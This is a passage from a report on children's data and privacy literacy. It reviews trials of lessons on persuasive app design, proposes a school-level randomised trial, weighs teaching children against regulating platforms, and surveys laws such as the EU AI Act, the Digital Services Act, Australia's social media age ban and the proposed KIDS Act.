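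A Spanish replication was less successful. *Effects of a Values Alignment Intervention on the Improvement of Eating Habits* (2025) reports a trial with 592 pupils aged 12 to 16, whose classes were randomly assigned to the exposé or a nutrition lesson. The session lasted 50 minutes, half as long as the original. A week later, pupils who had read the exposé reported eating more fruit and vegetables, but part of this gain had disappeared after three months. They did not cut down on snacks and soft drinks at any point, although they now saw healthy eating as more in line with their values. Asked what made it difficult, pupils mostly mentioned taste, their friends and how addictive the food was.

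Brian Galla of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues applied the same idea to social media. *Values-Alignment Messaging Boosts Adolescents' Motivation to Control Social Media Use* (2021) covers two randomised experiments with 2,733 American high-school students aged 13 to 19. Galla explains in *Rebel With a Cause* that one group learned about companies' tricks, such as a pull-to-refresh gesture that works like a slot machine, and how these bring in advertising revenue. Other students either read about the benefits of avoiding social media or read nothing.

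Students who had learned about the tricks were more motivated to control their use straight afterwards, and the effect was stronger in girls. In the second experiment, they were still more aware of "addictive" designs three months later. Girls who had read the message also reported spending less time on the platforms than girls who had read nothing, according to Pittwire (2021), the university's news service. But they knew what the message had encouraged them to do. Because this may have affected their answers, the experiments are weak evidence that pupils act differently, though they are good evidence that their knowledge and motivation increase.

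The food exposé changed boys' purchases, while the social media message motivated girls more, so a teacher can't assume that one exposé will work for a whole class. The method is also awkward, because an adult who uses teenagers' wish for independence to get them to behave as adults would like is doing some behavioural engineering too. A teacher could admit this and invite the class to look for flaws in the exposé. For example, Galla and colleagues told students that half of American teenagers report feeling addicted to their phones, which does not mean that half are addicted.

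### Why pupils who want to change often don't

People often fail to cut their social media use even when they want to or have agreed to. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes experiments in which young adults who had averaged nearly three hours a day had to stay under 30 minutes. Of the 346 who provided later data, only 10 per cent managed this in even one week. In a further study with a one-hour limit and daily reminders, more than half of those given the limit exceeded it on every one of 21 days.

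Norwegian teenagers in *How do Norwegian adolescents experience the role of social media* described periods without internet access as liberating, but couldn't stay off social media once they returned to everyday life. Many blamed their own lack of willpower, and only a few mentioned how companies design the apps. A lesson on persuasive design might make such pupils feel less guilty without helping them to stop using the apps.

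Interrupting pupils as they open an app may help more than a lesson. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports an experiment in which an app on young people's phones intervened when they opened social media, in one version by asking a question every fifth time. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, which seems to describe the same experiment, found that prompting reflection had no significant effect by itself. But when participants had to decide whether to continue before a social media app opened, their daily use fell by more than a third. They tried to open the apps less often, and when they did, they more often decided not to continue. Software can therefore handle recognition, which pupils find hard when they open an app out of habit.

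Pupils may struggle to remove a topic from their feed even if they know how it got there, because the right control can be hard to find. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's feed with accounts they ran themselves. They found that marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective direct way to tell the app to stop showing unwanted content, but TikTok had put the option where users wouldn't expect it.

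Friendships also make it harder for pupils to change how they use apps. In 2026 the British government tested three restrictions on 13- to 17-year-olds: 15 minutes a day for each app, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and no social media apps at all (UK government's *Social media restriction pilots*). Teenagers who relied on Snapchat to talk to friends felt the most cut off when they lost access, according to eMarketer's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. Pupils who would lose touch with people by giving up an app alone can give it up as a class and arrange another way to talk.

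Finally, a pupil can take every precaution and gain little privacy, because her friends may still post pictures of her and services can infer things about her from data on similar users. Pupils who learn this may come to feel that they cannot control their data, a feeling known as digital resignation.

Lessons might also protect pupils without changing what they do, for example if a girl sees the same pictures but no longer compares herself with them. One trial randomly assigned eight schools, with 892 pupils aged 11 to 15, to four weekly lessons in social media literacy or to lessons as usual. Six months later, girls who took the course reported slightly less restrictive eating and fewer symptoms of depression, but boys benefited little. Measuring only settings and screen time would not have detected these benefits.

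### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would follow pupils through all five links for a year. Pupils of 13 or 14 would suit it, since many platforms don't admit younger children. Chance would assign each school to one of three groups:

- The control group would have its usual lessons.
- The knowledge group would learn about data traces, inferred data and profiling.
- The practice group would spend the same number of hours on a shorter version of those lessons, and use the time saved to find controls on real apps, set up a pause before an app opens and agree on changes as a class.

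Comparing the knowledge group with the control group would show whether understanding is enough to change how pupils act. Comparing the knowledge group with the practice group would show whether some of the time is better spent rehearsing what to do. The researchers should assign whole schools to each group, because pupils talk to friends in other classes and use the same apps with them.

The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial that assigned pupils individually would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 pupils in each group. But pupils at the same school resemble one another, so each extra pupil from a school adds less information. If 5 per cent of the variation lies between schools and each school provides 50 pupils, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, to about 1,350 in each group.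 That means 27 or 28 schools per group, or more than 80 in all, before allowing for dropouts. Recruiting them would be hard. The Be Internet Awesome researchers wrote to about 5,000 schools, and 19 replied.

| Link | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explanations of a system the lessons didn't cover, such as a music app, marked by people who don't know the pupil's group |
| Recognition | Whether pupils notice steering during a task that they think is about something else |
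| Motivation | Whether they give up a small reward to keep their data private |
| Action | Settings, requests to companies, and what they type into a chatbot that the researchers run |
| Protection | Data that reaches trackers from a sample of lent phones, unwanted topics in the feed, sleep and wellbeing |

Some of these measurements have precedents. Desimpelaere, Hudders and Van de Sompel (2020), in *Knowledge as a strategy for privacy protection*, studied how privacy training affects what children disclose online. In *Children's perceptions of fairness in a data disclosure context* (2021), the same team examined what 496 children aged 9 to 13 actually disclosed, including the effect of offering a reward for their data, and asked how fair the children thought such requests were. Perceived fairness is worth measuring because a child who understands a trade and thinks it fair has no reason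 to refuse it.

Researchers should take screen time from the phone itself, since teenagers' own estimates agree only moderately with measured use. For *Objectively measured social media use and psychosocial wellbeing among adolescent girls*, Kosola, Mörö and Holopainen collected screenshots of phone use from 259 Finnish girls, a simple method that reveals less about the girls than tracking software would.

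A pupil who has learned to guard her data may refuse to give researchers her screenshots. If the lessons work, the most careful pupils could therefore be missing from the results, making the lessons look useless. Researchers would need to count refusals in each group and rely mainly on outcomes that don't require access to a pupil's own phone, such as what she types into the researchers' chatbot. They should choose one main outcome in advance, preferably an observed action six months after the lessons. They should also tell pupils about the disguised tasks after the trial.

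*Reducing Adolescent Social Media Use* (2025) registers an American trial that runs until the end of 2027. The trial tests whether money or commitment devices, which help people bind themselves to a decision, lead teenagers to use social media less, but it does not test lessons. Another registered study, *Adolescent Social Media Use and Welfare*, asks teenagers about giving up social media with their class or their whole school. Their answers could help in planning the practice group's joint decisions.

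The pattern of results would matter more than any single figure. If pupils in the knowledge group understood more but acted no differently from the control group, schools would have a reason to replace some explanation with practice. If pupils in the practice group used every control they could find but trackers still received as much data as before, more lessons of either kind would be unlikely to help.

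## Should children be taught to resist, or should the systems be changed?

Ella did not design the video app's feed, choose her school's maths software or decide how long a chatbot company keeps her messages. Some critics ask why she should have to change her behaviour when the companies could change theirs.

### The case against making it the child's job

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in a May 2026 speech that what matters is "whether social media should have access to young people", which reverses the usual question (Malay Mail, 2026).

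Many of the risks are outside a child's control. A service can infer things about Ella from data about similar users, whatever settings she chooses, and she can't refuse software that her school requires. If adults teach her about these risks but leave them in place, they make her responsible for something she can't prevent.

Lessons also take a lot of time to achieve a small change. England has more than 600,000 pupils in each year group, so a single 45-minute lesson on autoplay takes up more than 450,000 hours of pupils' time, and schools have to repeat it for the next year group. A company could turn autoplay off for every child's account by changing one default setting, which would also help pupils who missed the lesson.

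The pupils who most need protection may learn the least. The Finnish course seems to have done little for the weakest pupils, whereas a default setting protects them as well as it protects the strongest.

David Buckingham, a British researcher on media education, warns in *Who needs data literacy?* (2022) against "passing the buck to education" so that governments can avoid anything more difficult. He writes that British politicians have offered some form of literacy as the answer to screen violence, internet safety and fake news in turn, while removing media education from the curriculum. Sonia Livingstone, who led the LSE research on children's privacy, made a similar complaint in a 2018 blog post, calling media literacy "everyone's favourite solution to the problems of regulation". If a child is later harmed, a company or a minister can use the fact that she was taught about the risks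 to deflect responsibility.

The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre on digital society, recommends shifting responsibility for data protection from individuals to states, international organisations and companies. An expert panel that advised the European Commission in 2026 wanted platforms to prove that their services are safe before offering them to minors, according to e-Enfance's *European panel recommendations on the protection of minors online*.

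It is hard to show that lessons let governments do less. England published its draft curriculum in the same year that Britain announced a social media ban for under-16s, so more teaching doesn't have to mean less law. Buckingham's history suggests that politicians praise literacy and then neglect it, but it is weaker evidence that lessons ever replaced a law that would otherwise have passed. Even if the political argument is wrong, the argument about control is sound, because no lesson can give Ella a choice that the software doesn't offer.

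### Why teach it anyway

Few of these critics want to abolish the lessons. Buckingham argues that society needs both education and regulation. The Weizenbaum Institute also asks schools to explain data collection better and to involve pupils in decisions about the AI systems they use there.

A law can keep children away from a danger without preparing them for it. Renee Jones, whose teenage son was at first a plaintiff in a case against Australia's social media ban, told reporters that the ban would leave young people ignorant about the dangers. She wanted her son to be able to identify them himself (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). The Australian government has compared the ban to a minimum drinking age (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). That comparison also supports Jones's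 argument, since schools in countries with a drinking age still teach pupils about alcohol.

Simeon de Brouwer of the digital rights group EDRi said of the European Union's plans that platforms would target young people "as soon as they're a day older than the threshold" (McNeil and Chan, 2026, *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13*). He was arguing for rules on the companies' business model, but his prediction is also a good reason to teach pupils how feeds work before they reach that age.

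Another reason is that laws take a long time to have any effect, and children grow up in the meantime. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, traces one duty in the EU's Digital Services Act. Since 2024, Article 28 has required platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The Commission took until July 2025 to publish guidelines on what this means. The European Parliament noted that the guidelines were not binding and said they should do more about profiling and addictive design. In February 2026, about two years after the duty took effect, the Commission found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommender system broke the Act, but the finding was preliminary and carried no penalty.

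Supporters of education also argue that people who understand these systems can demand better ones. *Critical is not political* (2021) calls on data literacy teachers to learn from fields that promote political participation and challenge existing power structures. Pupils have some opportunities to take part. The Finnish pupils wrote to decision-makers, and the EU has consulted children about its planned consumer protection law, the Digital Fairness Act (Janta, Copping and colleagues, 2026, *Findings from the consultation with children on The Digital Fairness Act (DFA)*).

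This is the least tested of the three replies. Nobody seems to have followed pupils long enough to learn whether data lessons made them more active citizens. The largest recent changes in the United States came from lawsuits by states and families, and most of the people behind them never had such lessons at school. But they had to learn how the products worked, which suggests that understanding helps, even if school isn't the only place to get it.

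The reply also holds only if lessons cover more than how to change settings. A 2025 review by Janne Fagerlund, Lauri Palsa and Pekka Mertala found that practical skills threaten to crowd out the other aims of data literacy, according to the University of Jyväskylä's *Are the aims of education forgotten in the digital world?*. A pupil who learns only how to turn off autoplay may conclude that dealing with it is her responsibility. If she also learns that someone chose to leave it on by default, she can ask who could make them change the default.

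It is reasonable to use law for risks that children can't see or refuse, and lessons for choices that depend on what they want. Newfoundland and Labrador's unauthorized collection of health-plan numbers was a matter for the law, but no law can settle whether Ella is happy with how she spent an hour on pony videos.

### What pupils learn from their school's own software

A school can teach pupils about privacy while requiring them to use software that records them. Pekka Mertala, a Finnish education researcher, argues that pupils learn from both the lesson and the software. His 2020 article, *Data (il)literacy education as a hidden curriculum of the datafication of education*, uses "hidden curriculum", an established term for what schools teach without meaning to.

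Mertala describes an invented eight-year-old called Milla. She registers her attendance by holding an electronic tag to a reader, then does maths on a platform that analyses her answers. Next, an app on her own phone records her reading aloud. In physical education she wears a heart-rate monitor. The gym wall shows the whole class's heart rates, and pupils earn points for staying in the target range. Milla has spent the day practising being measured without having a lesson about data.

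According to Mertala, children like Milla learn to see data as accurate. A Finnish kindergarten chain told parents that activity wristbands made it easy to track the quality of children's activities. The wristbands detected arm movements, so they could miss a child pedalling a tricycle with both hands on the handlebars. If the teacher treats the wristband's number as the truth, the child probably will too.

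Children also learn that they have no say in whether anyone collects their data. Mertala cites a Finnish third-grader who came home with a list of apps to install on their own phone. One used the microphone to record the child's speech and sounds in the home, and its maker reserved the right to use the recordings commercially and pass them on. The school told the father about the app but did not ask his permission. Commercial services offer similar take-it-or-leave-it terms, but a child can't choose to stop attending school.

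Mertala calls these arguments "speculative and hypothetical" and did not test them on pupils. The LSE study fits them to some extent, since children there trusted their schools with data and rarely thought about it. But that trust could come from knowing kind teachers and have little to do with software. Surveillance at school could also have the opposite effect. If a pupil's history essay triggers an alert about violence, the experience may make her much more sceptical of automated judgements than a lesson could. Researchers could measure the effect of monitoring software by comparing pupils' attitudes at schools that introduced it at different times.

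*Data Privacy Literacy as a Subversive Instrument* (2022) makes a harsher version of the argument, accusing schools of hypocrisy for promoting privacy while allowing companies to extract pupils' data. It describes educational technology as a "hidden pedagogy of oppression". "Oppression" is a strong word for software such as maths apps, and some of the data helps teachers notice which pupils are stuck. The charge of hypocrisy is harder to dismiss, at least where a school has never checked what its software collects.

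Schools could turn the contradiction into a lesson. Buckingham suggests that pupils analyse how their own school gathers and uses data about them, but doubts that many schools would allow it. A class could list the programs it uses and ask the school office what data each one records, who receives it and when it is deleted. Questions the office can't answer may also show the head teacher what the school doesn't know about its pupils' data.

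### Lessons written by technology companies

Where governments don't pay for media education, Buckingham expects most data literacy lessons to come from the charitable arms of the companies whose practices make the lessons necessary. Google's Be Internet Awesome, the obvious example, is free and ready to use, which matters a great deal to teachers with little time to prepare.

Jonathan Seale and Nicole Schoenberger analysed the programme in a 2018 article, *Be Internet Awesome: A Critical Analysis of Google's Child-Focused Internet Safety Program*. They concluded that it presented Google as impartial and trustworthy, and told children little about what companies do with their data. In the programme, the dangers came mostly from other people, and children were taught to deal with them by behaving more carefully.

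University researchers have taught about YouTube, which Google owns, very differently. Jeremy Grosman and colleagues in Belgium wrote a lesson in which pupils design algorithms for recommending YouTube videos, apply them with pen and paper, and discuss the results. Hyeon-Seon Jeong and colleagues simplified the lesson for South Korean fifth and sixth graders. According to Buckingham, the pupils debated the value of different kinds of data in detail. Payne's course at MIT also asks pupils what YouTube's recommendations are for.

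| | Be Internet Awesome | University lessons on YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause trouble | Scammers, bullies and careless friends | The company too, through the goals it sets for its software |
| Why data matters | Other people may see it | The platform uses it to choose what pupils watch |
| What could change | The pupil's behaviour | The recommender system |

Google's omissions don't make its advice on passwords wrong, and a course on online safety can't cover everything. But if a school treats such a course as all the privacy teaching its pupils need, they may learn to hide their address from strangers and never consider what the company that wrote the lesson knows about them. The randomised trial of Be Internet Awesome found no improvement even in the privacy habits that the lessons do cover.

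Independent lessons can be slanted too, as Payne's one-sided account of YouTube's goals shows. Ina Sander developed a framework for teaching about datafication partly with Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance (*Critical Datafication Literacy*, 2023). Such a partner is likely to tell pupils more about companies' power than about why people enjoy their products.

Company lessons and independent ones aren't always easy to tell apart. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a charity, developed its Experience AI lessons with Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory. To judge whether a funder has influenced a lesson on tracking, a teacher can check whether the examples include the funder's own products.

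### What the law already takes out of children's hands

The main rules differ in whom they protect and how much force they have.

| Rule | Ages it protects | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN children's rights committee's General Comment 25 | Under 18 | Guidance to governments since 2021, with no penalties |
| UK children's code | Under 18 | In force since 2020; companies had until September 2021 to conform |
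| EU ban on adverts based on profiling minors | Under 18 | In force for all the platforms it covers since February 2024 |
| EU AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on emotion recognition in schools | All ages | In force since February 2025 |
| Amended US children's privacy rule | Under 13 | In force since June 2025; companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of it |
| Australia's minimum age for social media | Under 16 | In force since December 2025; the High Court heard two challenges in November 2026 |
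| EU KIDS Act | Under 18, with limits on accounts under 15 | A proposal that still needs approval |

### Profiling and targeted adverts

General Comment 25, from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, has the broadest aims. It asks governments to ban the profiling of children for commercial purposes, including profiling based on inferred characteristics. It also objects to routine or indiscriminate digital surveillance of children, and mentions schools explicitly. The comment interprets a treaty that nearly every country has joined, but the United States has never ratified the treaty, and no regulator can fine a company for ignoring the comment. Education still has to deal with almost every risk the comment covers, though pupils can quote it when they write to a minister.

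The UK children's code has more force, because the data protection regulator takes it into account when enforcing the law. Under the code, online services that children are likely to use should switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, and should not nudge children into weakening their privacy settings. However, a service can keep profiling that is essential to what it offers, and a company that runs a video app can argue that a personal feed is essential. In March 2025, more than three years after the deadline for companies to conform, the regulator opened an investigation into how TikTok used the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend videos. British pupils therefore still need to understand feeds and to decide whether to turn on optional profiling when an app offers it.

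The EU's ban on profiling-based adverts is narrower and clearer. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms may not use profiling to choose adverts for users they are reasonably certain are minors. The Act doesn't require platforms to collect extra data to identify minors, and it exempts the smallest companies. A child who signed up with a false age can easily lose this protection, so pupils who give false details to protect themselves need to know that a false age may bring them more targeted advertising.

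The ban doesn't cover other adverts. An advertiser can still show a toy pony beside a pony video, because the advert is matched to the video and not to the child, and an influencer can still praise a product for money. The ban also doesn't stop a platform from using a child's profile to choose ordinary posts. But the largest platforms must offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling. A teacher could have older pupils find that option and compare the two feeds.

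The US children's privacy rule relies on parents. Companies need a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13, if their service is aimed at children or they know the user's age. Under the amended rule, they also need separate consent to share the data with outside companies, unless the service can't work without sharing it, and they may not keep the data indefinitely. The FTC dropped a proposal to restrict notifications that use children's data to draw them back to an app. It also decided not to add inferred data to the rule's definition of personal information, and left out planned changes on school software while the education department considered its own rules.

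An American child of Ella's age would lose this protection on her next birthday. Until then, a parent decides, often on a small screen while the child waits. Lessons for pupils don't reach these parents, so a school that wants the rule to work might do better to invite the parents to an evening session.

### Manipulation and emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit a weakness such as young age, to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply to a companion chatbot that pushes a vulnerable child towards self-harm. It probably doesn't apply to most everyday steering, such as a feed that keeps Ella watching for ten more minutes. A chatbot that makes her feel guilty for saying goodbye may also fall short of "significant harm", unless someone can show the harm it did her over months. Children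 therefore still need lessons about small, repeated pressure.

The Act also bars schools from using AI to infer pupils' emotions from their bodies, for example from faces, voices or heart rates, except for medical or safety reasons. An EU school that copied the Chinese trial of brain-monitoring headbands would probably break this rule. Mertala describes a Chinese school where cameras scanned classrooms every 30 seconds and sorted pupils' expressions into categories such as happy, angry or confused. He calculates that this produces about 200,000 records per pupil in a school year. Pupils in the EU shouldn't have to learn to resist such a system, because their schools may not install it.

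Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text, so software can still search a pupil's messages for signs of distress if it complies with data protection law. The ban also doesn't cover an app like Estonia's Clanbeat, where pupils report their own moods. Pupils still need to know that what they type at school can reveal how they feel, and to know who might read it.

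### Minimum ages

A minimum age for social media accounts takes the decision to join away from the child. Australia's law requires ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, while children face no penalty.

The results so far are modest. Australia's online safety regulator found that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4 per cent just before or as the law took effect to 42.1 per cent in a survey of 803 children in March and April 2026. But 81.5 per cent had used such a platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

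Two more alarming figures should be read with care. Government research found that seven in ten children still had accounts, but this probably refers only to children who had accounts before the ban. A study in the *British Medical Journal* found that 85 per cent still used restricted platforms. ABC News gives the participants' ages as 12 to 17, while *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives them as 12 to 15. If the study included 16- and 17-year-olds, some of the users it counted were not breaking any rule.

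Children can watch many videos without logging in, and a platform can still record what they do and recommend more. They may also lose protections that depend on the platform knowing their age. An Australian thirteen-year-old therefore needs to understand data traces at least as much as before the ban, and her teachers can't assume that she has stopped using these platforms.

The Australian government responded in June with a plan to double the maximum fine and let the regulator demand more evidence from companies (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). The Senate delayed the changes in July (Stan, *Australia's child social media ban is failing. The Senate delayed the fix*, 2026). In November the High Court heard two challenges to the law, one from the online forum Reddit and one from a rights group, which argued that the law violates freedom of political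 communication.

Other governments acted before they knew whether Australia's law would work. France passed a ban for under-15s in 2026, due to be enforced from that September, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*. On 17 September the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would set one system for the whole EU. Under-13s could not have their own accounts on the social media and video platforms it covers. Children of 13 and 14 could have only a "mini account", set up by a parent and limited to one hour a day, as Smalley (2026) explains in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. From 15, teenagers could open accounts by themselves.

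The age limit got most of the attention, but the legal scholar Stephan Dreyer points out that it is a very small part of a draft with more than 40 articles (*Der geplante EU KIDS Act*). The rest of the draft does more to answer the objection about responsibility. It would bar platforms from using autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks or rewards for regular visits in ways likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. These duties would apply until a user turns 18. Galissaire notes that the proposal also has rules for games, AI companions and general chatbots. If it became law unchanged, teachers could spend less time on how to resist streaks and more on how chatbots persuade people.

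That may be years away, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree. The Parliament may want stricter rules. In November 2025 it called for a minimum age of 16 and a ban on engagement-based recommendations to minors (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). Galissaire's list of services also omits the learning platforms and monitoring software that schools choose, so pupils would still depend on their schools to check those.

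Age limits also create a new privacy risk, because a platform can't exclude children without checking everyone's age. Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objects that the KIDS Act would expand intrusive checks and undermine the privacy of all users (*EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, 2026). The seriousness of the risk depends on the method, since a check that confirms only that a user is over 15 reveals far less than a copy of a passport. Pupils will need to know the difference, because a child who gets used to showing websites her face or passport on request may also show it to a fraudulent one.
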